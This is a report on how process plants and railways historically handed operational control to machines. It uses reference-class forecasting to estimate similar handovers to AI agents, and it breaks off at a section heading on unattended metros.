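# How long safety-critical industries took to hand control to machines, and what that implies for AI agents

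## What is operational authority, and how can past handovers forecast new ones?

Oil refineries, chemical plants, railways and airlines run equipment that can kill people if it is not controlled properly. Since the middle of the twentieth century, each of these industries has passed some control decisions from people to machines, often by letting a machine advise before letting it act. These transfers give machines operational authority, the power to change a running system without a person approving each action. Many of the transfers can be dated, which gives one way to estimate how long the next ones will take. The next candidates include AI agents, which plan and take actions through tools and are usually built on a general-purpose language model.

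In a refinery, for example, a furnace heats crude oil to the right temperature before distillation, and a fuel valve controls that temperature. Under manual control, an operator reads the temperature and turns the valve. In advisory mode, a computer reads the temperature and recommends a change, such as closing the valve by four per cent, and the operator decides whether to make it. In closed loop, the computer calculates the change and moves the valve itself. The furnace is in supervised operation while an operator sits at the console, able to switch back to manual. It is in unattended operation if the operator goes home and the computer carries on, perhaps with an alarm that rings a phone.

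The handover is the step from manual control or advisory mode to closed loop. Sending the operator home later transfers no authority, because the computer already has it, but it removes the person who could take it back. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator, since the usual design leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then has to take over the valve in the worst conditions after hardly touching it all year.

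### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between an operator and a computer comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people on the surface work the arms and sensors of remote undersea vehicles. The version that later became standard has ten levels.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
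| 2 | Offers every option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

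Operational authority begins at level 6, where the machine acts unless a person objects, rather than waiting for approval as it does at level 5. The scale does not measure whether anyone is present, so a level 7 furnace controller can run with an operator at the console or in an empty building.

Twenty-two years later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single ladder into four, one for each function a system performs: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. Each function can be automated to a different level. At the furnace, instruments may gather all the readings and software may predict the temperature, while a person still picks the valve position. When a pilot dials in a new altitude, the pilot has made the decision and the autopilot does the flying. A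 single score would put both cases somewhere in the middle of the ladder and hide the difference between them. Operational authority depends only on the last two functions, and the machine must perform both.

Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber, another human-factors researcher, that these models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that their predictions differ from what people see in practice. This is a serious objection to using a level to predict how well a control-room crew will cope. It matters less when the scale is used only to determine whether somebody approved an action before it happened.

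### One task at a time

The furnace also shows why a refinery has no single date at which it became automatic, because control comes in layers. A small controller holds the temperature at a target value, called the set point. A person or a larger computer chooses the set point. At the layer above, someone decides which crude oil to run. The bottom layer can be in closed loop for decades while the layers above it stay manual. The division of work also depends on operating conditions. Operators may let the computer control the plant in steady running but start it up by hand, just as pilots let the autopilot hold altitude for hours but steer to the gate themselves.

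Each entry in a historical record of handovers has to name a task, the conditions and a date. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, similarly defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. Scales that grade whole systems work poorly for this purpose. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, assigns level 1 to systems that perform a single automated task, level 2 to those that perform a range of tasks, and level 5 to those that perform all tasks without oversight. A train that had driven itself for thirty years with nobody aboard would rank near the bottom. The scale combines how much a machine can do with how far people let it act alone, and only the second is authority.

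### Optimising control and protection functions

Besides the computer that trims the fuel valve, the furnace has a second automatic system that cuts off the fuel if the temperature passes a fixed limit. This is a protection function, a separate system that only stops or limits a process when it becomes dangerous. The first system performs optimising control, which means it keeps choosing among many acceptable states in search of a better one.

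Protection functions often received automatic authority first, partly because they can take so few actions that an engineer can list and check them all. A fuel cut-off has only one. When a protection system acts by mistake, the usual result is lost production, whereas an optimising controller that errs can push the furnace towards the limit as easily as away from it. Protection also has to be fast, since a pressure surge may be over before an operator has read the alarm. Even a simple mechanical device can have this authority, as a spring-loaded relief valve on a boiler does when it opens without an operator's approval.

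Stopping is a safeguard only where the stopped state is safe, as it is for a furnace. An aircraft at cruising height has no safe stopped state, so protection in aviation has to consist of limits and manoeuvres, which are harder to prove harmless. Protective and optimising systems also depend on each other. A plant can trust a less thoroughly proven optimiser because an independent cut-off, built to a stated reliability or "safety integrity level", backs it up. A forecast for optimising control based on the delays for fuel cut-offs and relief valves would be far too short.

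### Learned controllers and AI agents

"AI" covers two different kinds of system that could control the furnace. One is a learned controller, a control program trained on data or in simulation for one narrow task. It might read forty temperatures and pressures and output one number, the valve position. Nobody wrote its rules, and a particular output may be hard to explain, but its inputs and outputs are as fixed as those of the controller it replaced, and an engineer can clamp the output between two values.

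An AI agent comes without that boundary. If told to cut fuel use, it could read the maintenance log, write a script, change several set points and message the night shift. What it can do depends on the tools and permissions people give it. Defining an agent's task therefore largely means listing the commands it may issue without approval.

Official usage of "agent" is looser. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, treats machine learning, language models and agents separately. But its definition of an agent covers any software that processes data, makes decisions and starts autonomous actions using AI or machine-learning models, so a learned controller that moves a valve could qualify. The guidance also notes that engineers usually build randomness into language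 models, so the same input can give different outputs, which does not happen with conventional plant controllers. Older protection systems mostly fall outside these categories, because the guidance lists "a class of safety instrumented systems" under algorithms that do not learn.

Researchers have also defined levels of autonomy for AI agents. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build in-house, uses the same five levels and sets stricter governance for the higher ones.

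At the approver level, the agent asks for a person only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition the user set beforehand, so it already holds operational authority over everything else. Feng and colleagues also warn that users may stop paying attention and grant meaningless approvals. An operator who clicks "yes" four hundred times a shift without looking has authority only in the written procedures, and a historian who relied on those procedures would misdate the handover.

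### Forecasting from past cases

People usually guess when AI agents will run furnaces by considering what the models can do, what they get wrong and who would object. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this kind of evidence singular information, and called evidence of how similar cases turned out distributional information. They argued that people rely on the first and neglect the second, and so underestimate how long things take. For example, a building finishes on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak weather, and the chance of at least one of these may be quite high even though each is unlikely. Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually last.

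Kahneman learned this while on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, as *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) recounts. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member then thought back over comparable teams and estimated that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

The procedure in Kahneman and Tversky has five steps: choose a reference class of similar cases, work out the distribution of outcomes in it, make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judge how predictable such outcomes are, and pull the estimate towards the class average accordingly. With class average $m$, intuitive estimate $x$ and a correlation $\rho$ between past predictions and outcomes, the corrected estimate is

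$$m + \rho\,(x - m).$$

Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. Suppose he can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 per cent of the time. The correlation $\rho$ is then roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. Under standard assumptions, the range around a forecast is the range for the whole class times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so a correlation of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8 per cent. For handovers, $\rho$ is itself a guess, and a forecaster who sets it low will get a forecast close to the class average, with a range nearly as wide as that of the whole class.

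Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested the procedure. Construction planners, who have plenty of past projects to draw on, later adopted it; *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) uses a shorter, three-step version. Handovers in hazardous industries are few by comparison, and sparse data make the extremes of a distribution unreliable even where the middle is sound. The method may also miss outcomes beyond all historical precedent, as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges, though it strongly favours the outside view.

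Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of an effective cure for leukaemia among problems so nearly unique that past cases hardly help. The date when an AI agent first becomes able to do some job looks similar. But the wait between a machine working and an industry letting it act has many precedents, because operators, regulators and insurers have been through it with other machines. Kahneman and Tversky recommended a similar change of measure for development projects, comparing them by percentage overrun when they are too different to compare by cost.

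Forecasts from past handovers are subject to the reference class problem, which philosophers have argued over since John Venn in the 1860s. Every case belongs to many classes, and different classes give different forecasts. An agent that adjusts furnace set points is a change in refinery control, a piece of safety-critical automation and a language-model product, and language-model office software can spread in months. Kahneman and Tversky described the trade-off in choosing a class but did not resolve it. A broad class gives a better estimate of the distribution but may be too mixed to be informative. The cases in a narrow class are more alike, but possibly none of them resembles the new case.

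A useful reference class shares the features that plausibly cause delay, such as who must give permission, how serious an error would be and whether the system can stop safely. Another is how predictable the system's surroundings are. According to *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019), designers of factory systems can assume a closed world, so those systems need relatively little testing, while a vehicle has to cope with settings its designers never saw. This is a reason to put process plants and aircraft in separate classes at first, and to pool them only if their delays turn out to be similar. The forecaster should also choose the classes before looking at the durations, and then try more than one. If two defensible classes give estimates of ten and thirty years, the forecast should report both.

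### Four clocks

How long a handover took depends on which two events you measure between, even for the same machine. Four intervals cover most of what the histories record.

| Clock | Starts | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Development clock | First serious project | First closed-loop service |
| Attendance clock | First supervised operation | First unattended operation |
| Diffusion clock | First closed-loop service | A large share of the sector |
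| Site clock | Advisory trial at one site | Closed loop at the same site |

A serious project here means a funded attempt to run the task in closed loop on real equipment, by an organisation able to use the result. Patents and proposals do not count, because including them would add decades to almost any history. Service means ordinary production or carrying paying passengers, which excludes demonstrations. "A large share" has no natural threshold. Half of the plants, lines or aircraft is reasonable, but industry statistics often give a different proportion of a different total, and this report then states that figure alongside the date.

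The development clock ends at first service, when the diffusion clock starts, so the two times can be added for a single technology. The site clock runs within the periods the others measure. It is usually the shortest of the four because it excludes the time spent inventing the machine and persuading managers elsewhere to adopt it. The site clock doesn't apply to some tasks, such as pressure relief, because relief valves never went through an advisory trial.

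Some handovers are still unfinished, so only their minimum duration is known. Statisticians call these censored cases, and dropping them makes past handovers look faster than they were. Suppose two tasks took 10 and 14 years to hand over and a third is still waiting after 40. The two finished cases average 12 years, but the average of all three must be at least 21. The median is 14 no matter when the third one ends, which makes it the safer summary when some cases are unfinished. Airliners are a real unfinished case, since autopilots have flown them for generations but the attendance clock is still running, with pilots on board.

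## How long did process plants take to let computers run them?

Process plants handed over different layers of control to machines at different times. Machines much simpler than computers have moved refinery valves since the 1930s. In March 1959, about three years after the project started, a computer began to control part of a Texaco refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, becoming the first digital computer to control an industrial process. Even now, the software that works out a refinery's most profitable settings often lacks the authority to apply them.

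### The layers of control

The bottom layer consists of single-loop controllers, like the one that holds a furnace at its set point. A refinery, chemical plant or paper mill typically has between 500 and 5,000 of them, according to Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, a study from the control-system maker Honeywell. Almost all of them follow one rule, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The valve position $m$ depends on the error $e$, which is the gap between the set point and the measured value:

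$$m(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

If the furnace is too cold, the first term opens the fuel valve in proportion to the shortfall. The second keeps opening it for as long as the shortfall lasts. The third closes it slightly as the temperature climbs, so the furnace doesn't overshoot. The constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set the strength of each term.

The layers above work more slowly. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, give these typical intervals:

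| Layer | Acts every | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Single-loop controller | Second | One valve |
| Multivariable controller | Minute | The set points of many single-loop controllers |
| Unit optimiser | Hour | The targets for one unit |
| Plant-wide optimiser | Day | The targets for every unit |

How often each layer acts helps explain which layers spent time in advisory mode. Nobody can approve a correction every second for a thousand valves, so the bottom layer had to go straight from manual control to closed loop. An optimiser that runs once an hour can stay in advisory mode for years because a person has time to review and reject its recommendations.

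The bottom layer was automated without computers, using controllers that ran on compressed air. These became standard in the oil, gas and chemical industries during the 1940s, according to Pitt's *Taking a Look Back at Control*. In 1951 an American company was designing a refinery for a site in Asia, and the officials in charge asked it to leave out most of the automatic controls so that thousands of people could have jobs watching gauges and working valves, even if the product was worse. After careful study, the designers replied that this was impossible because refineries could no longer run without automatic control.

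### Port Arthur, 1956 to 1959

Engineers proposed computer control almost as soon as there were computers. In *Control and the Digital Computer*, Bennett (2002) traces the idea to a 1948 article in *Scientific American* and a fuller proposal by two Shell engineers in 1951. Stout and Williams (1995) explain in *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* that the idea was not practical until computers were small, reliable and fairly cheap, and companies were willing to sell them. Ramo-Wooldridge, one of these companies, had worked on the US Air Force's ballistic missiles since 1953 and wanted civilian customers. It started the project with Texaco in 1956.

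They chose a catalytic polymerisation unit, which turns propylene into gasoline. Ramo-Wooldridge's computer, the RW-300, took in 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Five moved the reactor's feed valves directly, and the other nine changed the set points of conventional controllers. The system went on line on 12 March 1959, so development took between 2.2 and 3.2 years, depending on when in 1956 the work began.

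Six months earlier, in September 1958, Louisiana Power & Light had started up a Daystrom computer at its plant in Sterling, Louisiana. Bennett counts this as the first industrial computer installation, but the computer only monitored the plant. People still made and carried out every decision, so the plant had not handed over control.

The best evidence on how long a plant kept its computer in advisory mode comes from Ramo-Wooldridge, which sold the computers. Two months before Port Arthur went on line, *How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, 1959), by the company's director of engineering, set out the procedure it recommended to customers. The procedure began with a survey of two weeks to a month to find the process most likely to benefit. Two to six engineers then spent four to eight months writing equations for its profit, limits and product quality. They tested the program on simulated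 conditions before delivery. At the plant, the computer at first only read the instruments. Next it printed "operating guides", which operators examined and carried out themselves. This stage might last "for days or weeks". Once the operators and engineers were confident in the computer, they connected its outputs to the controllers one at a time.

The site clock in this plan is therefore only weeks long. This is a salesman's plan, not a record of actual installations, which may have taken longer. But even an advisory stage of several months would have been a small part of the three years at Port Arthur.

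Phister had a commercial reason for keeping the advisory stage short. Raw materials, weather and the condition of the equipment changed the best settings several times a day, and sometimes every minute. Printed advice would either go out of date or require a table too cumbersome to use. A complete system cost $200,000 to $300,000, and the buyer was supposed to recover that within two years, which required closing the loop.

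The consequences of failure were also mild. The conventional controllers stayed in place, and if the computer stopped, an auxiliary device held their set points at the last values until an operator took over. Phister expected the computer to stop every couple of months and wanted plants to drill their operators regularly for it, 24 years before Bainbridge described how operators lose skills they rarely use.

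At Port Arthur the share of propylene that the unit converted to gasoline rose from 80 to 91 per cent, and the $98,000 computer paid for itself in under three years, by Pitt's account. In January 1960 Monsanto began using an RW-300 to control an entire ammonia plant. Phister predicted that in "ten years or so" a modern refinery or chemical plant would have a computer connected to every process unit. By 1965 the United States had about 400 process computers and Britain 54, according to Pitt, while Bennett puts the number in industrial control at over 1,000. Their use had grown quickly from nothing, but they were still far from being connected to every process unit.

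### Direct digital control

Most of the outputs at Port Arthur still passed through conventional controllers. In direct digital control, the computer replaces those controllers and works the valves itself. The arithmetic is light. If the computer samples a measurement every $T$ seconds and leaves out the derivative term, which tends to amplify noise, the PID rule reduces to a small change in valve position at each step $n$:

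$$\Delta m_n = K_p\,(e_n - e_{n-1}) + K_i\,T\,e_n$$

The computer needs to store only the previous error, so one machine can serve hundreds of valves in turn. Kloch and Schoeffler (1964) reported in *Direct digital control at the threshold* that in simulations it was enough to sample flows every second, pressures every five seconds and temperatures every ten.

The British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) began work on such a system in 1959 with the computer maker Ferranti, for a soda ash plant at Fleetwood in Lancashire. When the project became public in 1961, engineers at Monsanto hurried to try the idea. By March 1962 they had ten loops on one distillation column at Texas City under direct control. Every loop responded at least as well as it had under analogue control, and most responded faster and more smoothly. The Fleetwood system started in November 1962 with 224 measurements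 and 98 control loops, and it ran for three years. Monsanto was first by eight months, but its trial lasted only three months and was closer to a demonstration than to regular service, so November 1962 is the better date for the handover. ICI spent three to four years on development, about as long as Texaco.

Other companies were slow to follow, and their main worry was reliability. When an analogue controller fails, the plant loses control of one loop, but a computer that runs every loop can stop the whole plant when it fails. According to Kloch and Schoeffler, Monsanto, Corning Glass and DuPont wanted a computer that would be available 99.95 per cent of the time, or down for about four hours a year, and the machines on sale would have to become roughly ten times as reliable. The IBM machines at the centre of the US air-defence network already averaged four hours of downtime a year, but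 they had duplicate parts and cost $30 million each, so the engineering problem was to get the same reliability at a price a chemical company would pay.

In the meantime, many plants kept analogue controllers as a backup for their critical loops. If the computer failed to update a valve within a set time, the analogue controller took over automatically. Bennett notes that the established instrument makers promoted this arrangement strongly because it protected their market. The backups let plants hand over valves to computers that were not yet reliable enough to run them alone, but the plants had to keep buying some of the equipment that the computer was supposed to replace.

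A more lasting solution was to stop depending on one computer. In 1975 Yokogawa, Honeywell and Bristol introduced distributed control systems, which divide the control loops among many separate controllers. As microprocessors became cheaper, plants could also afford spare controllers.

### The paper mills

Some plants returned to manual control after installing computers. In the early 1960s the American company International Paper set up a process control group jointly with IBM, and the group later installed IBM 1800 computers in many of the company's mills to adjust the set points of analogue controllers. Richardson, an engineer who joined the group in 1975, recalls in the memoir *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* being "a bit spooked" by the sight of control knobs turning on their own. The group got several optimising routines to work, but visitors to a mill often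 found people running the process by hand. In the end the 1800 was "reduced to not much more than a data-gathering device". Because the computers stayed in the mills, a count of installations would not have shown the return to manual control.

The group then tried direct digital control with a cheap minicomputer, the SPC-12. Vibration shook its circuit boards loose, and chemicals in the air corroded its connectors. Whenever it stopped, the mill had to add an operator until an engineer arrived with a carload of spare parts from Mobile, Alabama, a four-hour drive from the mill at Panama City, Florida. No mill with an SPC-12 would give up its manual or analogue backup.

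International Paper solved the problem by installing ROLM computers, built to military specifications, in pairs. Both computers ran the same program, and each checked every 20 milliseconds whether it was the one in control, so the backup could take over in less than a quarter of a second. The company first tried the pairs on batch digesters, the pressure cookers that turn wood chips into pulp. A digester could sit with its valves closed for 15 to 30 minutes without much harm to the pulp, so there was time to restart a computer if both failed. The first pair was working at the Texarkana mill in Texas by the spring of 1978.

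In 1981 the company opened a mill at Mansfield, Louisiana, at a cost of about $650 million. The computers had no manual backup, so "either the computers ran or the mill shut down," in Richardson's words. He believes it was the first fully computer-controlled paper mill in the world. The group had also wanted the computers to run the burner safety system on the mill's recovery boilers, which can explode if water reaches the molten chemicals inside, and had shown in simulation that they could. Industry codes required the safety system to stay independent of the combustion controls, so it was kept separate.

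Nineteen years passed between Fleetwood and Mansfield. Computers were allowed to control valves throughout that time, but how much plant owners were willing to lose if the computers failed changed. Mansfield still had operators at its control panels, so even there the computers ran under human supervision.

### Model predictive control

Single-loop controllers cannot coordinate with each other, which is a problem when one valve affects several measurements. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, gives the example of a paper machine that dries its paper with steam. The operator can change the steam pressure in two dryer sections, and wants the right moisture at both the size press, partway along the machine, and the reel at the end.

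Suppose a disturbance leaves the paper 2 points too wet at the size press and 3 points too wet at the reel. Each extra unit of steam in the first section dries the paper by 1 point at the size press and by half a point at the reel. Each extra unit in the second section dries it by 1 point at the reel, but that section can take only 1 more unit. Two single-loop controllers would add 2 units in the first section and 1 in the second, which would bring the paper to its target at the size press but leave it 1 point too wet at the reel.

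Model predictive control treats the two loops as one problem. The controller contains a model of how each moisture responds over time to each steam pressure. At every interval it predicts the moistures $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the next $P$ steps and chooses $M$ future changes in steam pressure, $\Delta u_1$ and $\Delta u_2$, that keep the pressures within their limits and minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{P}\left[(y_{1,k}-r_1)^2+(y_{2,k}-r_2)^2\right]+q\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left[(\Delta u_{1,k})^2+(\Delta u_{2,k})^2\right].$$

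Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the target moistures, and $q$ is a penalty on abrupt changes. The controller makes only the first of the planned changes, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. In the example, if the penalty is negligible, the controller would settle on 2.4 units of extra steam in the first section instead of 2. The size press would end up 0.4 points too dry and the reel 0.8 points too wet, and the sum of the squared errors would fall from 1 to 0.8. But an operator who is used to single loops sees that the controller has pushed the size press past a target it could have hit exactly.

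In the 1960s companies tried to run chemical plants with the aerospace methods that computed the best path for missiles and spacecraft, and mostly failed. A missile's motion follows well-known mechanics, but every process unit is different and changes as its catalyst ages. The most profitable way to run a unit also tends to be right at its operating limits, and the aerospace methods did not handle such limits. Qin and Badgwell suspect that culture mattered even more, because the plants' engineers and technicians had never encountered the theory or thought it impractical.

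Model predictive control came from industry. Shell first applied its version in 1973. In 1964, Theodore Williams of Monsanto had thought 1972 was the earliest possible date. In 1976 a separate group described uses on a refinery distillation column, a power-plant steam generator and a plastics plant. The savings were modest, at $150,000 a year for the refinery column. Steadier running saved money mainly by letting a plant work closer to its limits without crossing them.

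By the end of 1999 vendors had installed more than 4,600 of these controllers, over twice as many as five years earlier. All but 93 used linear models, and 67 per cent of those vendors classified by industry were in refining. The total is a poor measure of how widely the technology had spread. Vendors decided for themselves what to count as one application, so a controller with a single variable counted the same as one with several hundred. The total also left out systems that operating companies had built or installed themselves.

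Desborough and Miller put the number of continuous-process plants in the United States alone at 8,320. If each of the 4,600 controllers had been in a different American plant, they would have covered at most 55 per cent of those plants. But the controllers were spread around the world and concentrated in refineries, many of which had several. Across the process industries as a whole, they had therefore probably not reached half of plants after 26 years, although they may have done so in refining.

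### Real-time optimisation

A real-time optimiser sits above the predictive controllers and searches for the most profitable way to run a unit or a whole plant. Far fewer plants use one than use predictive controllers. Oil & Gas Journal's undated article *Real-time optimization for refining* reports about 100 large refining optimisers worldwide, compared with 5,000 applications of advanced control.

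Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*, an interview with the engineer Umesh Mathur, describes the closed-loop version step by step. The software waits until the plant is running steadily. It then adjusts its model to match the latest measurements, since heat exchangers foul and pumps wear out. It reads in current prices and the limits operators have set, and searches for the most profitable settings within those limits. Finally, it sends the results to the predictive controllers, which move the plant towards them minute by minute. An advisory system does everything except the last step.

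*Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016) examined two closed-loop optimisers on crude oil distillation units in Brazil. One had a model of about 100,000 equations and completed 1,000 runs in three months, about one every two hours. Such optimisers are valid only when the plant is steady, but in one of the two packages the user decided what counted as steady by choosing a tolerance.

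*Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem* (Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, 2022) lists five difficulties that have held optimisers back. A good model is expensive to build. The optimiser may have to wait a long time for steady conditions before it can update. The calculation sometimes fails to reach an answer. Its answer can conflict with the production plan, which other staff drew up weeks earlier from average conditions. And the system needs a skilled team to maintain it, so companies without one often turn it off.

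Despite these difficulties, refiners can still use the optimiser as an adviser. Some of the difficulties even make this more attractive, because a person can discard an answer that is out of date or conflicts with the plan. Refiners also use the models offline to study new equipment or different crude oils. According to the Oil & Gas Journal article, these studies can easily bring more benefit than running the optimiser online. A company can therefore get a good return on its model without giving the optimiser any control over the plant.

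Mathur disagrees about the value of advice, arguing much as Phister did in 1959 that advisory optimisers "hardly ever provide sustained economic benefits". He says successful closed-loop optimisers typically stay on line at least 99 per cent of the time, and that refineries and petrochemical plants have run them for over 35 years, so the technology can work. But the 99 per cent figure applies to systems that companies have maintained properly, so it does not contradict the finding that many others get switched off.

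### Controllers that operators switch off

Installation dates overstate how much control machines have, because operators can take it back on any shift. Honeywell collected data on 26,000 PID controllers around the turn of the century. Desborough and Miller classed 36 per cent as "open loop", meaning that the controller was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30 per cent of the sampled time. Some were doing their normal job, such as bypass controllers needed only at startup. Many others were obsolete or had a fault that prevented anyone from running them in automatic.

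Similarly, as many as 30 per cent of predictive controllers were inoperative. In another group of about the same size, operators had set the limits so tightly that the controllers could hardly move anything. The control system shows such controllers as being in closed loop, even though they have almost no authority.

More recent figures are lower. Nash (2020) analysed data from 116 plants and found that 14 per cent of PID controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode, compared with a 1993 estimate of more than 30 per cent in manual. Part of that fall is probably real, since control systems have become more robust. But the 1993 figure came from one consultant's experience, and the plants in the 2020 analysis were customers of Nash's company, which sells monitoring software. Plants that pay to monitor their controllers are likely to look after them better than most.

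According to Nash, operators tend to switch controllers off and take over critical or dangerous loops when these run close to a limit, and they often say they feel safer in control themselves. But predictive controllers are meant to run close to limits. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, adds more ordinary causes. The model may no longer match the plant, an operator may have missed the training day, or the controller may not make anyone's shift easier, and some operators simply like running the plant themselves.

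Boder visited a refinery to find out why an optimiser on a catalytic cracker had been off for a long time. Over the years, the operators had gradually tightened the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had nothing left to adjust. A few sites prevent this by letting operators change only the essential limits and turn the controller on or off. An operator who dislikes what it is doing then has to turn it off, which alerts the engineers to a problem.

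## How long did railways take to run trains without drivers?

Railways began running passenger trains automatically in the 1960s, soon after the first refineries let computers adjust their valves. London Transport took about two years to go from its first tests to a regular service, which kept an operator in the cab. Trains with no staff aboard came later and have spread slowly. A line in Kobe, Japan, began running them in 1982, and at the end of 2023 such lines made up 11 per cent of the world's metro length. A mining company now runs ore trains across north-western Australia without a crew, but main-line passenger trains still carry staff.

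### The grades of automation

Metro engineers use five grades of automation, abbreviated GoA, to describe which tasks on a train are automatic.

| Grade | Who starts the train | Who drives and stops it | Who closes the doors | Who evacuates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver | Driver, with no automatic protection | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver, with automatic protection that can brake | Driver | Driver |
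| GoA2 | Driver, by pressing a button | Machine | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Machine | Machine | Attendant | Attendant |
| GoA4 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Control room, which sends staff |

GoA1 adds a protection function. At GoA2 the machine drives, so this is the first closed-loop grade, and it counts as supervised operation because a person is in the cab. At GoA3 the cab can be empty, but an attendant travels on the train. London's Docklands Light Railway works this way and, according to City Monitor, needs someone aboard to close the doors and deal with emergencies. GoA4 is unattended operation.

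The International Association of Public Transport's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* lists setting the train in motion as automatic at GoA2, although a person usually still gives the command to leave. It also lists handling disruption as automatic at GoA4. Software can hold a train or send it to the next station, but it can't lead passengers along a tunnel, so a GoA4 line still needs staff who can reach a stopped train.

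### London's automatic trains

London had an unattended railway long before it had automatic passenger trains. From 1927 the Post Office ran mail trains with no crew on an underground line 6½ miles long, as London Reconnections' *Automatic for the People* recounts. In the 1930s the Underground proposed a passenger shuttle without staff on its short Aldwych branch. The Ministry of Transport refused in May 1935 because it worried that smoke might fill the tunnel with nobody there to deal with it. At the time, a driver who needed help had to clip a telephone to wires in the tunnel, which passengers could hardly have done. Trains could already run between stations without a driver, but there was no substitute for the driver in an emergency.

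The idea of driverless trains came back with the Victoria line, the first new tube line across London for 50 years. NZPA-Reuter's *Automation In New Tube* (1962) reported that the line might have fully automatic, driverless trains. London Transport then tested automatic driving on older lines with a person still in the cab. It showed a converted train to the public on 21 March 1963, and from 8 April that train carried passengers on the District line between Stamford Brook and Ravenscourt Park. The ministry had approved the trial on the basis that the motorman stayed in the driving compartment, according to Hansard (1963), the record of Parliament.

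On 5 April 1964, automatic trains began a public service on the Central line between Hainault and Woodford. When a member of Parliament asked about these "driverless trains", the transport minister replied that the word was wrong because each train had an operator at the front to keep a lookout, work the doors and take over if necessary (Hansard, 1964).

The 1963 trial involved one train on one short stretch, so April 1964 is the better date for the handover. A BBC text reprinted in the Macau Daily Times dates the first tests to 1962, "after years of planning", which means about two years passed between the first tests and the handover. Including the planning would make the development period longer, but nobody seems to have recorded when the planning began.

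The Victoria line opened in 1968 with the same system. *Victoria Line Signalling Principles* (Smith, 1966), a paper by a London Transport engineer, describes two separate sets of equipment, one for safety and one for driving. The safety equipment picked up electrical pulses from the running rails. At 420 pulses a minute the train could run at full speed, at 270 it could run at up to 22 mph, and at 180 it could only coast, also at up to 22 mph. The emergency brakes came on if the train went too fast for the pulse rate or if the pulses stopped, so a broken wire or a failed generator would stop the train.

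The driving equipment picked up tones from short lengths of rail called command spots. One tone told the train to coast, and another told it to stop for a red signal. On the approach to a station, each tone stood for the speed the train ought to have reached by then:

$$f = 100\,v,$$

with the frequency $f$ in hertz and the speed $v$ in miles per hour. A train that passed a 3,000-hertz spot at 33 mph was 3 mph too fast, so it braked harder. If it passed at 27 mph, it released the brakes. No computer was involved, and the train stored no map of the line.

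The driving equipment was easier to replace because it was separate from the safety equipment. *Victoria Line* (O'Flaherty, Jones and Glover, 2019) reports that engineers replaced the driving electronics twice over the life of the original system, because safety did not depend on them. Changing the safety box would have taken considerable engineering effort, so the railway kept its original design until it replaced the whole system in an upgrade finished in 2012.

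*London's New Victoria Line*, a 1968 newspaper article by Thomas, described trains that drove themselves to the next station after the operator closed the doors and pressed two buttons. A person therefore still decided when to leave each station. On one early trip the buttons seemed to have no effect, apparently because a door had not closed. The operator stepped onto the platform to check it, and the train left without him. Engineers quickly changed the circuits.

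The operators also had to intervene when trains overshot their stopping marks. Smith expected trains to stop within five feet of the mark, compared with seven and a half feet at Hainault, but London Reconnections reports that they often ran past it, even though London Transport had built extra-long platforms to allow for this. Better electronics fixed the fault only towards the end of the trains' lives. With its original trains, the line never ran more than 28.5 trains an hour, although good manual operation could reach 30.

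London Transport estimated in 1963 that automatic trains would take 20 to 30 years to reach its whole network. In January 1980 a Central line train ran in a test without crew or passengers, and the *Evening Standard* announced driverless tubes by 1990. The Bakerloo and Piccadilly lines are still manual, according to Londonist. Sixty-two years after automatic trains began running at Hainault in 1964, no line in the city has reached GoA4, in which trains run without staff on board.

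### The first unattended metros

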